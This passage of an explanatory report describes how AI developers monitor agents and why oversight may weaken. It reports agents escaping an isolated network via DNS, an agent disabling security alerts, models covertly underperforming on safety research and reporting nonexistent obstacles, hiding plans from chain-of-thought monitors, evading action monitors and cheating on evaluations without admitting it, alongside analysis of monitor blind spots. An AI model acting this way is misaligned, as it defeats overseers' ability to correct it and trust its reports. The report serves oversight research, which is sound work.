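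An early alert also has to reach somebody. The July incident happened during evaluations, but under the October paging rules, only alerts from the most advanced training runs page people at night or at weekends. If agents escaped during an evaluation at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody saw the alert until 9 a.m. on Monday, the delay would be 63 hours, about twice the warning time in the replay. An automatic pause would solve this problem for the alerts that trigger one. In August, OpenAI expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. By the end of October, it was working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody had dismissed a critical alert in that time.

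On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. It used the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up website addresses. A network that blocks web traffic may still allow these look-ups, and a program can hide short messages in them. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

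The monitors worked on a live case that nobody had chosen for them, while the training run was still under way, but they did not prevent the escape. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second can write more than 50,000 in 18 minutes, enough to send out a password or a piece of code. In this case the model had only limited access to the internet. The incident also occurred in the kind of work that OpenAI gives the most attention, so monitoring is unlikely to be as fast everywhere else.

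OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live connection to the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out so it can find the gaps first. This reduces its reliance on monitors, because a missed alert does less harm if the network lets nothing through. If the network has a flaw, the monitors may still notice an agent using it.

### Stating what an agent may do

A monitor also needs a clear statement of what the agent may do. *How we measure alignment* gives an example from inside OpenAI, where a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and disabled security alerts.

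The agent was apparently trying to follow its instructions. A monitor that compared the agent's actions only with the user's words might have accepted the agent's interpretation, since a notification sent through Slack is a kind of Slack message. If a written rule had barred agents from changing security alerts, whoever asked, the monitor could have flagged the action without working out what the user meant or whether the agent was being deceptive.

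Whether an action is allowed can depend on the agent's task. Breaking into a server is the assigned task in a hacking evaluation but a serious violation during ordinary coding work. A monitor in the July evaluations would have needed a list of the computers the agents were allowed to attack. A monitor that flagged all hacking would have raised an alarm in nearly every session, and one that permitted all hacking could have missed the attack on Hugging Face. This is one reason OpenAI's investigating agent checks an evaluation's purpose before reaching a conclusion.

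A list of permissions is usually safer than a list of prohibitions, because nobody has to think of every possible offence. For the agent with the slow test, the statement might be:

- It may read and change files in one named project.
- It may run code on one assigned computer and contact no others.
- It may use only the credentials that the company has issued to it.
- It must ask the project's owner before doing anything else.

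Using the colleague's password breaks the third rule, and contacting an outside computer through DNS would break the second, even if nobody who wrote the rules had thought about passwords in old files or heard of the DNS method. Simple software can enforce part of such a list before the agent acts, so the AI monitors have fewer cases to judge.

Strict permissions can make an agent less useful. An agent that has to find out why customers are leaving may need sales records, support emails and survey results that nobody listed in advance. If it has to ask every time, it saves its owner little work, and the owner may start approving requests without reading them. Permissions also do little to control how an agent uses the data it is allowed to see. An agent allowed to read customers' emails can still summarise them dishonestly, and a monitor would have to judge that from the content.

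### Keeping monitors out of the reward

Penalising a model during training for behaviour that a monitor flags can make that behaviour harder to detect. Suppose a model gets one point when its program passes a set of tests, and it discovers that it can pass them by rewriting the tests. It writes "I will change the tests" in its chain of thought, and the monitor flags this. If the developer then takes the point away, the model can regain it by writing a working program or by cheating without writing that sentence, and the latter may well be easier. OpenAI has observed agents that continued to exploit their rewards while hiding this in their reasoning.

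OpenAI keeps the monitor's findings separate from the reward. When a training example triggers a monitor, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. The monitor runs alongside training, so training does not have to wait for an investigation to finish.

The drawback is that the model may receive a reward for misconduct that the company has detected. As a partial remedy, the September guidelines recommend removing tasks that a model can cheat on and adjusting the graders to penalise exploits. The automated graders should not see the model's reasoning. A model then loses points for rewriting the tests, which the grader can detect in its work, and gains nothing by leaving its plan out of the chain of thought. This probably works well for cheating that leaves traces in the finished work, but it helps less when the result looks the same whether or not the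 model cheated.

Monitors can still influence training through human decisions. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag a model during reinforcement learning, and uses the trend to decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. If the company kept changing runs until the flags stopped, it might select a model that hides its misconduct well. This pressure is much weaker than a penalty on each example, because people make few such decisions and can investigate the cause first.

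### Agents that customers run

OpenAI supervises customers' agents less than its own. A version of the monitoring system covers tool use outside the company by models that have crossed OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking ability, but it does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. Where supported, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams.

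This arrangement protects customers' privacy, but it relies on the user to respond properly. That makes sense when an agent has exceeded its instructions, since the user is likely to object, but it is a weak protection when the user asked for the harmful act. Diario TI reports that the system covers requests that use tools when they are made through one of OpenAI's programming interfaces but not through another, and that it may have less context when OpenAI has agreed to keep none of a customer's data.

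### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic described its monitoring in a risk report of August 2026, with data up to 15 July. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) summarises the report. The monitoring is offline, as OpenAI's was in March. An automated system reads transcripts of Anthropic's internal use after the agents have acted.

Anthropic's monitors are weaker models than the ones they check. A weaker model is normally cheaper, and the company may trust it more because it is less able to carry out a scheme of its own. But it may also fail to understand a clever plan. OpenAI's comparison of monitors built on different models suggests that the choice of model can greatly affect how much a monitor catches.

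Anthropic uses a separate monitor to search training data for signs that a model cheated to get its reward. The company says it does not train its models against this monitor. OpenAI takes the same approach to avoid teaching models to hide their cheating.

Anthropic says that most of its high-risk internal use takes place where the monitors can see it, but it does not publish percentages. It reviews some traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, or one transcript in 500. The chance that a sample of this size includes at least one of n bad transcripts is

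1 − 0.998ⁿ

If a habit shows up in 1,000 transcripts, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 86%, so Anthropic would probably notice it. If an incident is confined to a single transcript, the chance is 0.2%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to learn how a model usually behaves, but very poor at catching a rare and serious act.

Anthropic had incidents too. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic monitored only a sample of some traffic, including the traffic from those tests. Both companies therefore had their lightest monitoring in evaluations that asked agents to hack. They may have thought that a test environment needed less monitoring because it was supposed to be closed off. In hindsight these evaluations needed more, because they give an agent both a reason to attack computers and practice in doing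 it.

Google DeepMind also published an account of its internal monitoring between July and October 2026. Like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, its approach uses several layers and depends on access to the models' reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic had let outsiders review their monitoring by the end of October, but Diario TI's comparison mentions no such review at Google DeepMind.

All three companies consider this dependence on written reasoning fragile. OpenAI says its advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. Probes and network logs work even when a model doesn't write down its plans, but they give less information about why it acted. If the reasoning became less informative, OpenAI's reviewing model would have to rely more on the agent's actions, and in the invented password case it might see only a login with a valid password.

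## Whether overseers can keep up with stronger systems

Anthropic checks its agents with weaker models, which are easier to trust but may miss a clever plan. If a company instead used a stronger checker, such as a second copy of its newest model, the copy would understand the original's work, but the company would have no more reason to trust the copy than the original. The copy would need its own checker, which would also need to be checked.

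The Etzionis faced the same regress with their guardians. People can usually manage it, because an auditor is about as clever as the accountant she audits, and a third person can audit her. AI companies cannot count on overseers being as capable as the systems they oversee. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the Singapore Consensus that developers now use AI to oversee AI even in safety evaluations, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

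### How scalable oversight would break the regress

Scalable oversight is a family of methods meant to let a weaker overseer judge the work of a stronger system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues described it in 2016 as making good use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman and colleagues described it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The later version is harder because a reviewer who is short of time can check a sample, but sampling doesn't help one who cannot tell good work from bad.

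Most of the methods rely on the fact that judging an answer can be easier than finding it. A hard sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve but only a minute or two to check. Researchers look for ways to give other tasks the same property. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. If the question is whether a tenant may end a 200-page lease early, the judge could not analyse the whole lease, but if one debater claims that no clause allows it, the other can quote the clause that does. In a related design, a strong model must produce solutions that a weaker model can check. Process supervision judges each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer, which can work better in mathematics, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

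Another approach allows for mistakes by the overseer. Developers train a strong model on a weaker model's judgments and hope it learns what those judgments were meant to convey. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for AI agents, summarises an experiment by Burns and colleagues in which the strong model outperformed its supervisor but fell short of its own full ability. A strong model may learn the right method from flawed judgments if it knows enough to recognise the errors, but it might also learn to give whatever answers its supervisor would mark as correct. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger models deceived their weaker supervisors, and did so more as the gap between them grew.

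Developers would link such methods in a chain to break the regress. A model that people already trust oversees one that is slightly stronger. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted overseer of the next. People then have to vouch only for the first model, provided every later check works.

*Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Companies do monitor their agents for signs of misconduct, but that is easier than establishing that a stronger system's work is correct.

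### Guards and Houdinis

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chances change as the gap widens. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

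p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. This rating can differ a lot from the model's rating in a game. Below some minimum level of general ability, small improvements don't help. A slightly cleverer toddler would still lose every chess game. Above that minimum, skill at the game rises with general ability until the player has nothing left to learn. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is far more intelligent. An overseer that has reached this upper limit can match any opponent at the game, so the choice of task matters a great deal.

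The success rates below are for a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points above the first trusted Guard's. They are estimates from the fitted ratings, for a chain of overseers with the best number of links.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to find the one secret Mafia member | Helps Guards more than Houdinis | 13.5% |
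| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two debaters have argued | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault that the Houdini has put in a program | Helps Houdinis more than Guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping in a role-play | Helps Guards, hardly affects Houdinis | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time, so at this gap debate improves on guessing by less than two percentage points. In the other games, a random player almost never wins, so a rate of 10% reflects some skill.

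The low rates have different causes. In Wargames, a stronger Houdini did little better than a weaker one, so the low rate seems to come from the game being hard for a weak Guard against any opponent. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often mainly because their altered programs worked more often. Among working programs, those from stronger models were no harder for the Guard to detect.

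These games differ greatly from the work of a real company. The researchers told the Houdinis to misbehave, and a simulated escape is much easier than a real one. People could often spot the hidden faults in the programs at once. The players were also models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have far surpassed. The exact percentages are therefore of little use for judging oversight in late 2026. The large differences between the games will probably stay relevant for longer. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for tasks that favour the overseer and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent.

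### Chains of overseers

A chain of oversight succeeds only if every link does, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each link. Adding links makes each step smaller and therefore safer, but it also adds more points where the chain can fail.

Suppose a game gives the overseer a 300-point advantage when the Guard and its opponent have the same general rating, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game for either side. If the target Houdini is rated 400 points above the first Guard, a single Guard would be 100 points behind in the game and would win 36% of the time. With one intermediate model, each Guard would face an opponent only 200 points above it and would be 100 points ahead in the game.

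| Links | Guard's lead in each game | Chance at each link | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 100 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 167 | 72% | 38% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |

Two links are best here, though the improvement over one is small. If the game gave neither side an advantage, a chain would lower the overseer's chance of success. One Guard would win 9% of the time, while two links would each have a 24% chance, or about 6% together. Chains therefore help only when the overseer already has an advantage in the task. The calculation also treats the links as independent. In practice, if the first overseer approved a model with a hidden fault, that model would become the next overseer and might approve others with the same fault.

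Companies release new models often, so they would have to repeat the process. If each round had a 10% chance of failing, and one failure meant losing control for good, the chance of still being in control after k rounds would be 0.9^k. That chance falls to half after about 6.6 rounds, or a little over three years at one round every six months. Engels and colleagues propose calculating this "control half-life" for real systems once tests are realistic enough to supply the numbers.

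### Help for a weak overseer

A less capable overseer can partly compensate by thinking longer. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor got better at monitoring a strong agent when it was given more computing power to think about each case. The extra thinking helped more when the monitor could also read the agent's chain of thought. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also helped. These gains cost money and depend on the agent continuing to write informative reasoning.

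Clear instructions may matter more than a monitor's general capability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors on a task that a 20-line program could do perfectly. The monitors had to notice when a value was the wrong kind for its field, as if an agent had entered an account number in a date field. The models stayed near chance and on average fell 39 percentage points short of the best possible result. When one added sentence told them to check that the value was the right kind, models reached 99.7% and 100%. The experiment found no link between a monitor's general capability and the size of its shortfall, but with nine models it could have detected only a strong one.

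This is encouraging for simple checks, because a company can keep a weak, trusted monitor and tell it exactly what to compare. It helps less with a new kind of misconduct, because someone has to think of the comparison before adding it to the monitor's instructions.

A monitor's instructions also go out of date. According to Help Net Security, the Oxford and SaferAI researchers point out that a new model behaves differently from its first day of use, but the monitor keeps applying rules based on the old model's behavior until someone updates them. The delay is longest when staff receive a model before anyone has built a monitor suited to it. An overseer that had caught up with one model could therefore fall behind again when the next is introduced.

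### Which properties oversight depends on

How hard an agent is to oversee depends on both the agent and the monitor. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR proposed that measurements of monitoring could help determine how much monitoring an agent needs before a company can use it safely.

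*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examined how monitorability would change as AI develops. It drew on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and other organisations. The report concluded that existing methods largely worked, but only because of features that today's AI systems happen to have. For example, models reason and store their memories in readable text. A reviewer can compare an agent's note that a customer "has approved refunds up to £500" with what the customer wrote, but if the agent stored that memory as a list of numbers, the reviewer would first need a way to translate it.

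The report identified more than 20 ways in which such features could disappear. It counted a problem as "likely" if its team judged that the problem had a 55 to 75% chance of reaching the stated severity before AI systems take over all AI research. The experts disagreed about some of the most important questions, such as whether developers will switch to latent reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in its internal state without writing anything down. They also disagreed about whether companies could prevent harm by watching actions alone, if they could block or undo the suspicious ones.

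Jordan Taylor, the report's lead author, wrote on the forum LessWrong that he personally thought oversight was "pretty decent" for now. He thought overseers could usually catch a model that deliberately misbehaved, either from its chain of thought or because it admitted what it had done.

### What the December measurements found

UK AISI then tracked many of these features in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

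One test measured how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. The researchers gave models mathematics problems and rated each one by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved only those that would take about six, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese article on the findings.

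This matters because a monitor can read a plan only if the model writes it down. A model that has to write out anything harder than a six-minute problem will leave a record of most complicated plans. If the limit is 40 minutes, the model could work out more of them without writing them down. But a mathematics problem provides all the facts at the start, whereas an agent planning something over several days has to look things up and respond to surprises, so it may still need written notes. The test also shows only what a model can do unaided, not how often it plans anything harmful this way.

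In another test, the researchers explicitly told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still had difficulty doing it throughout reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. The report gives no figures for how often models leave content out in normal use.

Models also noticed that they were being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was under evaluation. An overseer who sees good behaviour in such a test cannot tell how much of it would continue in ordinary work.

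A simulated escape test used a monitor that saw only the models' actions. Recent models evaded it in up to 45% of the attempts they did not refuse, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to hide or needs a lot of reasoning. It saw no sign that the trends would reverse on their own. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, 凤凰网科技 reports, so the decline affects more than one company's models. The mathematics result is the clearest of the measurements because an examiner can mark the answers right or wrong without judging what the model intended.

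### Why training can empty the chain of thought

Training can unintentionally make a model harder to monitor. OpenAI keeps its monitors' findings out of the reward because penalising what they find could teach models to hide their plans. This can happen even if a model never decides to hide anything. Suppose a model cheats 1,000 times during training, writing its plan in its chain of thought 900 times and cheating without writing a plan the other 100 times. The developer's monitor reads the reasoning and removes the reward in the 900 cases, but the other 100 are still rewarded. Because training makes rewarded behaviour more common, later cheating will increasingly happen without a written plan. The number of alerts falls, and the developer may believe that the model has become more honest.

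Leaving the monitor out of the reward avoids this pressure, but developers may have other reasons to train the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, gives process supervision as an example in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). Process supervision rewards good reasoning step by step. This may make a model safer, but it also trains the text that monitors rely on, so one method of oversight could weaken the other. The Forum accepts that process supervision could be the right choice even if the reasoning becomes less informative.

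Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* summarises figures OpenAI published on how well models could control their own chains of thought when told to, across more than 13,000 tasks. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, but GPT-6 Astra managed 60.9%. Astra also sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that a monitor would read its reasoning. OpenAI considers a high score undesirable because an overseer can learn less from text that the model can shape.

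According to Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*, OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that the company did not intend this. The cause is uncertain. The Information had reported that a new technique for improving performance might have made the reasoning less transparent, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor over time.

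OpenAI also reports that Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well behave better, but the number of flags would also fall if the monitor caught less of its misbehaviour. Suppose an older and a newer model each misbehave in 1,000 tasks. A monitor that catches 80% of the older model's cases and 40% of the newer model's would raise 800 flags for the older model and 400 for the newer one. OpenAI would need the monitor's miss rate for each model to tell whether behaviour improved or monitorability declined.

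OpenAI has since found a case that its monitors did miss. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the company's researchers noticed that Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported nonexistent obstacles during safety research. In most of these sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do badly, and the monitors did not flag it. The researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the work was described as safety research, compared with about 16% when it was described as capabilities work.

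The motive is unclear, though Marcus Williams suggested that the model may regard the safety tasks as suspicious but not want to refuse them openly. This behaviour is hard to detect for a monitor that reads one session at a time, because each session looks like an ordinary failure, and Astra failed most of the items under both descriptions. The pattern appears only when someone compares many sessions. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising evaluations and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

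### How reliable AI auditors are

METR used AI to read the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. By the end, OpenAI allowed METR to process up to 400 million tokens a minute, as much as about 1.2 million people could read in that time. METR therefore could not check most of the AI's findings.

Hall and Thompson collect the caveats that METR published with its findings. The analysis agents were often unreliable and may have made errors that nobody caught, and their biases probably influenced the investigators' impressions. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR also had no protection against deception by its analysis agents. These caveats do not undermine findings that investigators could confirm from a few passages or other records. They matter more for claims about what was typical or absent, because nobody can verify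 from a few passages that something never happens in 1,300 transcripts.

Hall and Thompson then tested AI auditors on cases with known answers. They used MALT, a METR collection of transcripts in which AI agents attempt software and research tasks. In October 2025, human reviewers had labelled some of these transcripts for misconduct. Hall and Thompson gave them to two models from METR's original test, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and to three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, which refused to label the transcripts.

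The auditors looked for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to score well on a task, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. All of them caught an OpenAI model, o3, that had changed the function that scored its work, but this was an easy case because o3 had written in its chain of thought that every submission would now pass.

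Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors work well for estimating how common misconduct is, but are not good enough where a company has to catch nearly every instance. The arithmetic makes this clear. An invented auditor catches 80% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. It reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 800, or 8%. The true share of bad transcripts is then

(0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04

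The company can accurately estimate that about 400 transcripts are bad, but it can't reliably tell which ones. Of the 800 transcripts the auditor flagged, 320 are bad and 480 are false alarms. The other 80 bad transcripts are among the 9,200 that the auditor passed.

The formula for estimating how many transcripts are bad works less well when misconduct is rare. If the true false-alarm rate were 5.1% rather than the assumed 5%, the estimate would be about 13 bad transcripts in 10,000 when there were none, so a company looking for a handful of escapes could not rely on it.

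The human labels limit the study too. Most of the sandbagging came from models that researchers had told to underperform, with the instructions edited out of the reasoning afterwards. A model that did this unprompted might leave different traces. People also can't label misconduct they don't recognise. When an agent's work becomes too difficult for the reviewers, they can no longer make an answer key, so nobody can measure how many cases an AI auditor misses. The regress then returns, because the only available judge of the auditor would be another AI.

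### Layers that fail together

If no overseer is reliable alone, a company can use several. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same cases. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of harmful actions defeat all three layers at once, perhaps because each layer believes the same plausible explanation. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining actions. The share that gets past all three is

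0.05 + (0.95 × 0.053³) ≈ 0.0501

or about 5%. The layers have exactly the same individual scores as before, but together they let through 50 times as many harmful actions.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that get through, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 10 |
| Three layers with a shared blind spot | 501 |
| Four layers with the same blind spot | 500 |
| Three layers, one of them independent of the others | 53 |

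Adding a fourth layer of the same kind stops one more action in 10,000. Replacing one of the three with a layer that still misses 10% but fails independently stops about 450 more. A company that can afford one improvement should therefore usually look for a different layer before buying a more accurate version of one it already has.

The company can measure part of the problem without understanding its cause. It runs all three layers on the same 1,000 harmful test cases and counts the cases that all three miss. If the layers failed independently, all three would miss about one case. If they all miss the same 50, they share a blind spot. The count covers only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to include.

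Using different models is the easiest way to make layers less alike. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research by Panickssery and colleagues showing that a language model can recognise its own outputs and scores them higher than other models' outputs. The paper suggests running the checker on a different model from the agent, which also reduces the risk that two copies of one model will collude. But different models can still share a weakness. All nine monitors in *The Oversight Gap* missed the same simple mismatch, and a tenth would probably have helped less than the extra sentence of instructions did. Models from rival companies learn from much of the same public text, and engineers may give them almost the same instructions.

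Building monitors from different data can make them less likely to miss the same kind of misconduct. For example, one team could use past incidents while another works from an independent list of what agents must never do, without seeing the first team's examples. Both monitors would still have trouble detecting misconduct that leaves no sign in the transcripts they read.

A company needs a different source of evidence for such cases. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes a UK AISI study that ran five models 475 times each in cybersecurity tests. All five cheated. When asked about it afterwards, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often did not mention the cheating either. Reading a model's reasoning and questioning the model both rely on its own account,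 so the two checks can easily fail together.

Network logs, activation probes and comparisons between large groups of sessions depend much less on that account. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues think methods that read a model's internal state are a promising fallback, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Redwood Research has proposed that outside evaluators verify companies' reports on how much step-by-step computation their models, including those used only internally, can do without leaving readable text. A company could learn from such reports that several of its layers were about to weaken at the same time, though the reports would not catch a harmful action.

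## Human supervisors, off switches and rollback

A human supervisor is a different kind of layer from an AI monitor. She did not learn from the same text as the agent she supervises, and she can phone a supplier to ask whether an invoice is real. But she is slow, gets tired, and may see only what the agent shows her. How much protection she adds depends on when she steps in, what she knows then, and what she has the power to do.

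### Before, during or after the action

Suppose a small firm has an agent that pays its suppliers. The manager could approve each payment before it goes out, watch a running list of payments and stop the agent if something looks wrong, or go through the bank statement on Friday.

| Form of oversight | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving beforehand | Enough to check each proposal while the agent waits | The proposed action, its consequences and the reason for it | To refuse |
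| Watching and interrupting | Constant attention, and a reaction before the action takes effect | A live view of what the agent is doing | To stop the agent without asking anyone |
| Reviewing afterwards | Hours or days, though the harm may already have happened | A complete record that the agent cannot alter | To reverse actions, change permissions or withdraw the agent |

Approving and watching differ most when the manager does nothing. If she goes to lunch, an agent that needs her approval waits, but one that she only watches keeps making payments. In an experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants oversaw Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, by watching a playback of its work on sites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into choices. If a participant let the playback continue, the researchers counted this as approval. An office that follows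 the same rule counts a supervisor's inattention as approval too.

People also supervise agents before there is any action to approve. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that software developers set limits for an agent in advance and plan with it, and also watch it and review its code. Because agent-written code is hard to review, some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct. That saves time but fails if the agent has changed the tests. How closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have left, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners.

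### An insulin pump and its overseers

The framework by Gaube and colleagues describes an oversight layer by its task, the people and tools that carry it out, the signals they receive and the ways it can fail. One of their examples is automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor measures the user's glucose, and a program predicts how the level will change and adjusts the background insulin from a pump. The user still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal.

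| | The person wearing the pump | Clinicians and the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Prevent dangerously low or high blood sugar now | Find recurring errors and correct their cause |
| Tools | Pump display, phone app, predictive alarms | Stored data, reports, simulators |
| Signals | Alarms, vibrations, trend arrows, shakiness, sweating | Time below the target range, frequent automatic suspensions |
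| Interventions | Override a dose, test blood from a finger, switch to manual | Change settings, update software, retrain the user |
| Ways to fail | Lost signal, flat battery, ignored alarms, trusting the display over symptoms | Missing data, exercise or illness that nobody recorded |
| Timing | Several times an hour | Every three months and after incidents |

Suppose the user rolls onto her sensor at night. The pressure makes it read low, so the program cuts her insulin and sounds an alarm while her real blood sugar starts to rise. She can correct this only if five conditions hold, which Gaube and colleagues set for oversight in general. The information must exist, here from a blood test that does not depend on the sensor. She must notice the alarm. She must interpret it correctly, because if she believes the false reading and eats sugar, she makes the problem worse. She needs the skill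 and authority to override the program, which a young child would not have. The override must also be practical at that moment, with test strips within reach.

The arrangement can work well because the user's symptoms and blood give her evidence that the program lacks. The manager of the payment agent has no such evidence of her own, so she needs to check the bank's own records or phone the supplier.

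### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a place at a school. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the supervisors must be able to:

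- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers allowed exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Requiring separate confirmation is sensible because each of two supervisors can easily assume that the other has checked. Gaube and colleagues found this kind of risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

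The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, has duties too. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

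Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the provider has to specify oversight measures but nothing obliges the deployer to carry them out. A court might well find that duty in Article 26, which tells deployers to follow the provider's instructions and mentions "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". Another of their objections is harder to answer: the law assumes that a person can understand the system's behaviour as it happens and then halt or reverse it, and neither may be possible with a fast agent.

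Many agents also fall outside Article 14, because they count as AI systems but not as high-risk ones. The firm's payment agent would probably fall outside it too, although the Act puts separate duties on the companies that build the general-purpose models that agents run on.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The duties for systems with certain listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties that summer. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety law. The listed uses include biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus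 on AI has been published*.

### Whether people catch the errors

A legal duty to supervise does little good if supervisors miss errors. Ben Green made this objection in a 2022 paper on policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Gaube and colleagues cite him for the claims that people may be unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that putting them in the role anyway may create an illusion of control. They add that when something goes wrong, the supervisor may take the blame for a design fault.

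Newer experiments test this problem in people supervising AI agents. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed data from 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same 18 actions during a morning's email, a trip to the airport and the evening afterwards. The user's instructions required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

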